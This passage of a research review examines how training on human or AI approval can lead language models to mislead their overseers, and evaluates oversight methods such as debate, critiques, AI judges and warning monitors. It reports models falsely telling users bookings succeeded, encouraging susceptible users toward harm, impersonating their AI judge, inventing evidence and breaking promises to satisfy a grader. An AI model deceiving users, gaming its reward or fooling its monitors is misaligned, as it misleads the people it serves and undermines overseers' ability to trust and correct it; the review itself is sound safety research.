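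Their remedy was to keep moving each copy to a different environment, so that it never benefited from changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the simulated news service. A chatbot developer could try something similar by having a different person score each answer. That would remove the benefit of slowly winning over one user, but it wouldn't solve the problem in the invented example, where persuasion is rewarded within a single answer.

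*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general account. In its model, the reward for each step is R_θ(s, a, s′), where s is the situation, a is the system's action, s′ is the situation that follows, and θ is the person's state of mind, including their beliefs, preferences and emotions. The action can change θ as well as s, so a system can earn more reward by changing the person so that they rate the same situation more highly. In the invented example, θ would include what the reviewer believes about the answer, and a persuasive answer changes that belief before she gives her rating.

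One of their examples is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. He hates the first one and rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. His total is 0 after two theories and +100 after three. A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

Letting the original Bob judge everything would prevent this. But if he started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would try to keep him one even after he had changed his mind. It could also push a man who longs to be a poet into becoming one, even if he would hate the life. Letting the final Bob judge is even more permissive, because the system can do anything to him as long as he ends up pleased. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF is closest to this option, since raters judge an answer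 after it has affected them.

Another option is to stop the system from planning ahead. This rules out slow campaigns of influence but not clickbait, which works immediately and only later makes people stop trusting the service. A system that plans further ahead can take that loss of trust into account, but it can also find slower ways to influence people.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives and found that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. The most cautious one allows only behaviour that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as the system doing nothing. If those versions disagree enough, the system can't do anything, as happens with Bob. People use tutors and therapists partly to change, so a system that avoided all influence would be useless for those jobs.

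One proposal is that developers should simply stop rewarding systems for influencing people, but somebody would still have to decide which influence is acceptable. The toy examples prove that training objectives can fail, but not how often they do. Developers can also sometimes train on the correct result instead of on approval. For example, whether a program works doesn't depend on what the reviewer thinks of it.

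### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of the loop on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models on two tasks and asked people to judge answers the models gave before and after training. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

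Wen and colleagues trained the reading model separately with two reward models, one that had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and one that had learned from general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Change in overall approval |
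|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The models barely became more accurate in any of the three cases. The evaluators didn't seem to be trying less hard, since they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them. After training, the reading-comprehension model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. The programs became harder to follow, so the evaluators relied more on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed.

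Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. The training software had cut the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), to fewer than 500 tokens each. They estimated that the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model wasn't given the passage at all, so it couldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

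Chandna and colleagues reran the version that used general preferences, this time with full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had left it at around 50%. They didn't rerun the other two versions or repeat the part with human evaluators.

A longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen's team. They say that cutting long texts is common in widely used training software, and that they hid the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to read it.

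Wen's team have a point about time, since many paid raters say their deadlines are too short to judge a task accurately, and a rater who hasn't read the passage can only judge how good the argument sounds. But someone with three minutes still knows more than a reward model that never sees the text, and a careful developer wouldn't normally train a model on questions it can't answer. The evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. After Chandna and colleagues' work, the likely explanation is that training on approval teaches persuasion when neither the model nor its judge can find the truth. When both had the full passage, being right was rewarded more than being persuasive.

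The programming result looks more reliable. The software truncated about a third of the problems and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' ratings.

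### Models that single out susceptible users

A model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will score its answer, so it can only exploit weaknesses that raters have in common. Users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, so a model trained on their ratings may also learn to exploit their individual weaknesses.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book travel for a user and the booking system returned an error. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see that the booking had failed, so the model learned to tell them it had gone through.

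In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but some rewarded encouragement. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were in this group, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also did this when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible.

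Such behaviour would be hard to catch by sampling. If 2% of users are susceptible, an auditor who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of seeing none that involve a susceptible user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't catch it either. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original.

The remedies Williams and colleagues tried only partly helped. Mixing in standard safety data improved the therapy chatbot's test scores but hardly changed its behaviour, even at up to three-quarters of the training data. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the booking assistant from claiming success, but the assistant then began talking users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather.

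Language models played all the users, and the researchers decided in advance what those users would reward. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if some people reward harmful answers, but not whether real people do. Researchers have since studied that question more directly.

### What real users reward

People seem to like being agreed with more than is good for them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 50% more often than humans did. If people had sided with the user in 40 cases out of 100, for example, the models would have done so in 60. The models affirmed users' actions even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone.

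The same paper reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Participants rated sycophantic answers as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. This is good evidence that flattery influences people and that they would reward it with their ratings. Neither experiment involved training a model on those ratings, so they don't show how much more sycophantic it would have become.

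Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's value judgements with the model's, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though that could still mean hundreds in every million.

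The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, since a transcript rarely shows what someone did next. But some transcripts showed that users had acted on conspiracy theories Claude had endorsed. Others showed users who regretted sending personal messages Claude had written for them, saying the words weren't really theirs.

The favourable ratings that Mitchell and colleagues mention came from a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. This fits Carroll and colleagues' account, in which a conversation changes the person who then rates it. A user who later regrets sending a message has probably already rated the conversation that produced it. But people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and a user may have liked other things about the conversation.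 Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some users may simply want to be told what to do.

They also checked whether this preference could carry over into training. They tested a reward model that developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, using a set of invented requests. It sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. A company that trained on its scores could therefore reward some of this influence despite trying not to. It's unclear how much of it would reach the finished model, because developers now also train on written principles and on examples that other models generate.

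The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The loop could produce such a rise, but so could a change in who leaves ratings or users confiding in Claude more. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any particular model.

These findings support an assumption in Williams and colleagues' simulation that some real users reward answers that could harm them. The findings don't show that commercial models have learned to find those users and treat them differently.

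### Influence on request

A model can also influence people because someone tells it to. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine studies at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants gave their view on a question about public policy, finance or health, then discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them to one side. For some participants, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative techniques. For others, they gave it the same kind of goal but instead told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read information cards that also favoured one side.

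Afterwards, participants gave their view again and chose whether to back it with a commitment, including a financial one. The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed between topics and countries. A company that tested its model only on British voters could misjudge its effect on Indian patients.

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, whereas rational persuasion offers evidence the person can examine. They counted how often the model used manipulative techniques and separately measured how far people changed their minds. More frequent use of these techniques did not consistently change people's minds more, so training a model to avoid a list of manipulative phrases could leave much of its influence intact. A change of mind doesn't prove manipulation either, because some participants may have been persuaded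 by a good argument.

The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, so these studies measured its influence but did not test whether training on approval had rewarded that influence. They also cannot show what the model would try to do without that goal.

### What the model is aiming at

Intent is the hardest of the three claims to test. Williams and colleagues had their therapy model write out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and it often showed a willingness to deceive users for that purpose. This would be evidence of an intent to manipulate if the reasoning reflected what produced the answers, but written reasoning doesn't always do that, and Williams and colleagues found that training had biased it towards justifying whatever had been rewarded. They drew no firm conclusion about intent.

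A more recent method relies less on what the model writes. A model that seeks approval should behave differently when its beliefs about what wins approval change. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training and were saved at different points in one training run. They generated thousands of fake memos, articles and other documents and trained two copies of each version on them. One copy learned that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

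Each copy then got a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise. Copies of an early version broke the promise in 40% of attempts when they believed the grader rewarded finishing, and in 24% when they believed it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, widening the gap from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

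The grader also gained influence over harmless choices, such as which quotation marks to use in code. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the late version followed the grader more than the early one did. Its choices between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed comparatively little. The increase in following the grader was clear on some tasks but uncertain on others.

This is stronger evidence about a model's aims than written reasoning alone, because Højmark and colleagues changed the belief and saw the behaviour change with it. It still isn't evidence of an intent to manipulate people. The grader was a program, and the model satisfied it by breaking a promise, without trying to change anyone's mind. The method also doesn't show whether a model pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. These versions also lacked the safety training that OpenAI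 gives the models it releases.

If a model like the late version believed it would be graded by a person who rarely looked beyond the summary, we might expect it to put its effort into the summary. Researchers could use the same method to test this. They could teach one copy of a model that human reviewers check the underlying work and another copy that reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, then give both tasks they can't finish. If the second copy hid its failures much more often, it would be adjusting its honesty to the reviewers' habits.

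## Which oversight methods hold up against a persuasive AI

A developer who finds that reviewers approve convincing mistakes can give them help from other models, arrange their work so that they judge more independently, or stop rewarding the model in training for winning them over. Researchers have seldom tested these remedies on people facing a model that training had made persuasive, so we often have to infer from easier cases how well they would hold up.

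### Debate between models

In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. The method depends on false claims being harder to defend than to expose when an opponent has a reason to expose them. The judge doesn't need to know the answer, but has to follow the exchange and recognise when one side has exposed a false claim by the other.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), people answered questions about science-fiction stories they couldn't read. The AI debaters had the full text, and software marked which of their quotations were genuine. People got 60% of the answers right on their own and 88% after a debate. They got 78% after questioning a single model that argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time.

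Khan and colleagues made models more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one another model rated most convincing. When AI models were the judges, more persuasive debaters led to more correct verdicts but more persuasive single advisers led to fewer, so persuasion may do less harm when both sides are skilled at it.

Later that year, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks of 128 questions each, with weaker AI models standing in for human judges. Debate beat a single adviser on all nine. But it clearly improved on the judge answering alone only when the debaters had read an article that the judge couldn't see. In tasks such as mathematics and logic, it helped a little or not at all. Much of the gain in the science-fiction study may therefore have come from debaters revealing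 facts from the story, so debate looks better at bringing out hidden information than at exposing bad arguments.

Two more recent studies used human judges who held misconceptions. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19. Their accuracy on factual claims rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after sessions with a single adviser. In 140 of the single-adviser sessions, the adviser argued for a false answer to a judge who had started out right, and the judge kept the right answer only 49% of the time.

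In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues used a newer model and obscure scientific topics, and gave the debaters no secret document. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a single adviser. The improvement is encouraging, but random guessing would get 50%, and the debate group started well below that. The study's five experiments averaged about 100 people each, so the nine-point gap in final accuracy between the groups could be due to chance.

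Combining several judges' votes after the debate raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Letting judges discuss the case with each other added nothing. We would expect both results if the judges' mistakes were partly independent and discussion spread some of them.

None of those studies isolated the effect of rhetoric. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) did, by having 369 human judges each read a debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a tactic such as jargon, logical fallacies or sheer length. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. Afterwards, only 30% of the judges could say which side had used the tactic. Those who could were less likely to have chosen that side (48%, against 63% of the others).

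Real debates might hold up better against these tactics. Liu and colleagues left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the padding or the fallacy. They also kept only tactics that had swayed at least one AI judge, which probably made the tactics stronger than average. But a model trained on judges' verdicts would also keep the tactics that worked.

Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the other judges. It would be easy to test whether asking every judge to list the physical evidence before deciding improves accuracy. It might not, because the judges who cited the evidence may have been better judges to begin with.

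The shift that Liu and colleagues found is similar in size to the gain from debate in the COVID-19 study, so a debate with one skilled manipulator might be little better than no debate. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that arguing for the truth helped AI models less than it helped human arguers, possibly because the models are persuasive on either side. If that also happens in debates, more persuasive models could reduce the advantage of arguing for the truth, which debate relies on, even though they increased it with AI judges in 2024.

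### Critiques and smaller pieces

A single critique from a second model takes fewer resources than a debate, but the judge has to check it, because a confident critic can also talk the judge out of a correct answer.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that one independent critique gave AI judges most of the benefit of a full debate on programming and logic problems. Debate helped in three of the five model pairings they tried, where judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge often just summarised the critique.

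There is less evidence about people. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although some of the flaws the critiques reported were not real. A rater with five minutes for each task has little time to check which ones are. If the critic identified the faulty line, or supplied an input that makes the program fail, the rater would depend less on how persuasive the critique is. A critic can also miss whatever the first model left out, especially if it sees only the finished answer or is a copy of the same model.

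Splitting the work into parts makes the reviewer less dependent on a persuasive summary, because she checks each part herself. This works only if any fault shows up in some part and she recognises it there. Going through the steps did expose the shortcut in the fruit-fly analysis that Passi and Singh described, but it could miss the mismatch in frame numbering they also described, because each program can look correct on its own. If the model decides how to split the work, it can also leave out important material without stating anything false, for example by omitting a murder from a chapter summary.

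Checking work part by part also produces more false alarms. If a reviewer wrongly objects to 1% of sound parts, they will raise at least one false alarm in 63% of faultless jobs with 100 parts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The checking is also tedious. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating.

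No study seems to have directly tested splitting, where people check the parts of a persuasive model's answer separately. The closest evidence comes from training with an AI judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) required a model to set out its solutions in short numbered steps, and it became less accurate than a model without that requirement. But the judge still gave one verdict on the whole solution, so this was a test of formatting more than of checking parts separately.

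### AI evaluators

An AI evaluator can replace the human judge altogether. It doesn't get tired, isn't limited to working hours, and costs far less. But using one assumes that it won't be misled by the tactics that mislead people, or by others that a person would catch.

The main experiment in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 paper shows how oversight by a weaker model can fail. A model learned to solve mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged its solutions. The judge's approval kept rising while the solutions' accuracy fell. The model had started inserting comments that impersonated the judge, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

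The judge stayed reliable for much longer when the researchers added a critic, which trained alongside the model and received more reward when the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, and with the critic it stayed near its peak instead of declining. But the critic also learned to persuade, and it won almost every time by writing a lot until the researchers limited the length of its responses. Against an even weaker judge, it invented quotations. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did.

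This is good evidence that opposition can protect an AI judge during training, at least in mathematics, although training with opposition also took longer to reach peak accuracy. The researchers could see accuracy falling because they knew the right answers, but a company training a model to give career advice might see only rising approval.

AI evaluators can also favour their own work. Elasky and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues (2023), who found that strong AI judges could agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time but were biased towards their own output. An evaluator with that bias could pass work that a human expert would send back, even if no one had tried to persuade it.

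Debate doesn't reliably help AI judges either. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly improve accuracy. When a panel consisted of copies of one model, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The reverse was true in panels of different models. A company that wants a second opinion should therefore use a different model.

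An AI can also warn people and leave the decision to them. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that flattered them, favoured certain brands or steered them in other ways. A separate model read the conversation and displayed a warning when it detected steering. People followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations without warnings and 53.7% with them. When people also had to write a response to each warning, they followed 63.0%, so the extra effort brought no detectable benefit.

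Four-fifths of participants never flagged a manipulative message, even though flagging was part of the task. Warnings seem to have helped people resist steering they hadn't recognised themselves, which is promising for overseers who can't tell they are being steered. But more than half of the steering still worked. Each group had only about 30 people, and the monitor checked for five known kinds of manipulation, so it might do worse against a kind nobody had described yet.

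### Protecting the overseer's judgement

Mitchell and colleagues collected many remedies that concern the overseer's working conditions, including recording a judgement first, planting errors and rotating staff. Because their paper is a position paper, the evidence for these remedies has to come from other work, which offers very little for some of them.

If a reviewer records her own judgement before seeing the AI's, the AI's answer can't anchor that first judgement. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises studies in which people who decided first relied less on wrong advice from an AI, and *Who Goes First?* (2022) found the same in clinical imaging. However, deciding first takes more mental effort, and experts who do it may ignore an AI that is more accurate than they are. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the methods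 of this kind that most reduce over-reliance also tend to frustrate people.

People may change their first judgement after discussing it with an AI. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants recorded an answer and then discussed the question with a model that they knew was usually right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model scored 75% on its own. Deferring to the model was mostly sensible, though participants weren't good enough at spotting when it was wrong. Reading arguments for both answers beforehand made people defer less and helped them in those cases, but it didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy.

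If a reviewer recorded that a program was unsafe but approved it after twenty minutes with the model, a colleague can ask what changed her mind. A good reason will usually be something the colleague can check, such as a test result.

An employer can plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command shows how much this can reveal. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss errors a break, a change of task or retraining, but no one has tested whether this makes people more vigilant.

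Assessing one person also takes many planted errors. A reviewer who catches 14 out of 20 could have a true detection rate from about 48% to 85%. To test resistance to persuasion, the planted errors also need explanations as polished as the model's own, or the employer will learn only who can spot crude mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to rate performance. Reviewers might then focus on spotting the planted errors, much as drivers focus on their ratings.

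Rotating reviewers is mostly a proposal. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, which is weak evidence that breaks would help. Rotation would also give a model less time to learn what convinces a particular reviewer. But the next reviewer will know less about the project, and if she reads the same convincing summary, she may make the same mistake.

Assigning oversight to someone who gains nothing from approval is also largely untested. For a programmer who uses an AI agent, it would mean asking a colleague to approve the code. The programmer's wish to be finished would then not affect the decision, but a second person who understands the work would have to spend time on it. The agent could still persuade the colleague unless the colleague looks at the code before reading the agent's account of it.

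*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts gave an AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own earlier estimate, and relied on it more under time pressure. This supports dropping tight deadlines and paying reviewers by the hour, though the evidence on pay is indirect because the study didn't vary it. Slower reviews would cost the employer more.

Paying evaluators for good judgement can remove a reason to ignore faults, but it can't give them the ability to spot those faults. Recchia and colleagues told some participants about a possible £6 bonus and found no significant effect. This was a weak test, because participants earned the bonus only if a model that imitated their questioning became at least ten percentage points more accurate, and nobody achieved that. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study earned more for correct judgements and still accepted many convincing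 wrong answers. An employer also has to know the right answers to pay for accuracy, and errors it has planted itself are one of the few cases where it does.

Overseers also need to stay motivated. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months while they reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the work repetitive, but a filter for choosing conversations made it more stimulating, and a feature for sharing conversations with other tutors created a sense of community.

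Neither change removed the tutors' doubts about whether their feedback mattered. Their doubts were reasonable, because the lecturer used the feedback to update the assistant only once. No interface can fix that, but telling overseers what happened after each objection might. The study didn't measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, so we don't know whether happier tutors oversaw it better.

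### Removing the reward for influence

Under all these methods, the model still benefits when its reviewer is easy to convince. Researchers have proposed two ways to change that.

One method is to penalise the model for changing people. Training would maximise r − λd, where r is the reviewer's rating, d is how far the model has moved her from what she would otherwise have believed or wanted, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the model's explanation raises her estimate of the chance that a program is safe from 50% to 90%, so d is 0.4. The penalty is the same whether the model has informed her about a safe program or misled her about an unsafe one. The developer could penalise only changes away from the truth, but would then need to know whether the program is safe, which is what the reviewer was supposed to find out.

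Nobody can observe d directly either. The developer can ask her what she believes, but the model may have influenced her answer, and the developer can't observe what she would have believed without reading the explanation. A randomised experiment can compare people who talked to the model with people who didn't, as Akbulut and colleagues did, but it measures an average effect, and we can infer little from it about any one answer. An average can also hide the worst cases. If a model moves 2% of its users by 50 percentage points and doesn't affect the rest, the average moves by one point.

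The other proposal is to let the model influence people but not reward it for doing so. In Carroll and colleagues' notation, the developer would replace θ, the person's state of mind, with the state she would have been in without the model's influence, so changing her mind would not affect the model's score.

A company could approximate this by having one person use a program with the model's explanation while another, who has seen only the program, rates it. This works best when the product and the explanation are separate. With medical advice or a research summary, the argument is the product, so the second reviewer reads the persuasive part too. The developer must also know every way the model can affect the rating through a person, because training still rewards the model for using any that the developer overlooks. A model with no incentive to influence people may also do it by accident.

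Both proposals require the developer to decide which version of the person counts. If the developer chooses the person as they were at the start, the system holds people to views they might have outgrown, a problem Carroll and colleagues described. The evidence for these ideas comes from theory and from simulations with mixed results, such as Krueger and colleagues' attempt to move each copy of a program to a new environment.

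When a computer can check the result, developers can base the reward on that check instead of a reviewer's opinion. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, training on verified answers reached 77.3% accuracy, higher than training with either kind of AI judge. But the model learns to satisfy whatever the check measures, as Wen and colleagues found when they rewarded a model for programs that passed two easy tests.

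The table rates the evidence for each method against the kind of steering it could counter.

| Method | Steering it mainly answers | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between models | Hidden information and one-sided persuasion | Moderate: human judges improved in three studies, but rhetoric still moved verdicts |
| AI-written critiques | Persuasive answers with faults a critic can point to | Moderate with AI judges, limited with people |
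| Splitting work into parts | Persuasive summaries | Weak: few direct tests, and faults between parts can escape |
| AI evaluators | Human fatigue and bad incentives | Mixed: a lone AI judge failed in training, and a critic helped in mathematics |
| Warnings from a separate monitor | Persuasion in conversation | Limited: one experiment with 150 people |
| Recording a judgement first | Anchoring on the AI's answer | Moderate for simple advice, weak for long conversations |
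| Planted errors | Inattention, which they measure | Good as a measurement, untested as a remedy |
| Rotation and breaks | Fatigue and influence that builds up over time | Mostly a proposal |
| Separating overseers from those who gain | Incentives to approve | Mostly a proposal |
| Pay that ignores speed and assent | Incentives to rush or agree | Indirect: time pressure increased reliance on AI |
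| Penalties for changing people | Persuasion that training rewards | Theory and simulations, with no reliable measure of the change |
| Rewards that exclude effects through people | Persuasion that training rewards | Theory and simulations, hardest to apply when the output is itself an argument |
| Training on verified results | Persuasion that training rewards | Good where a computer can check the whole task, poor where the check is partial |
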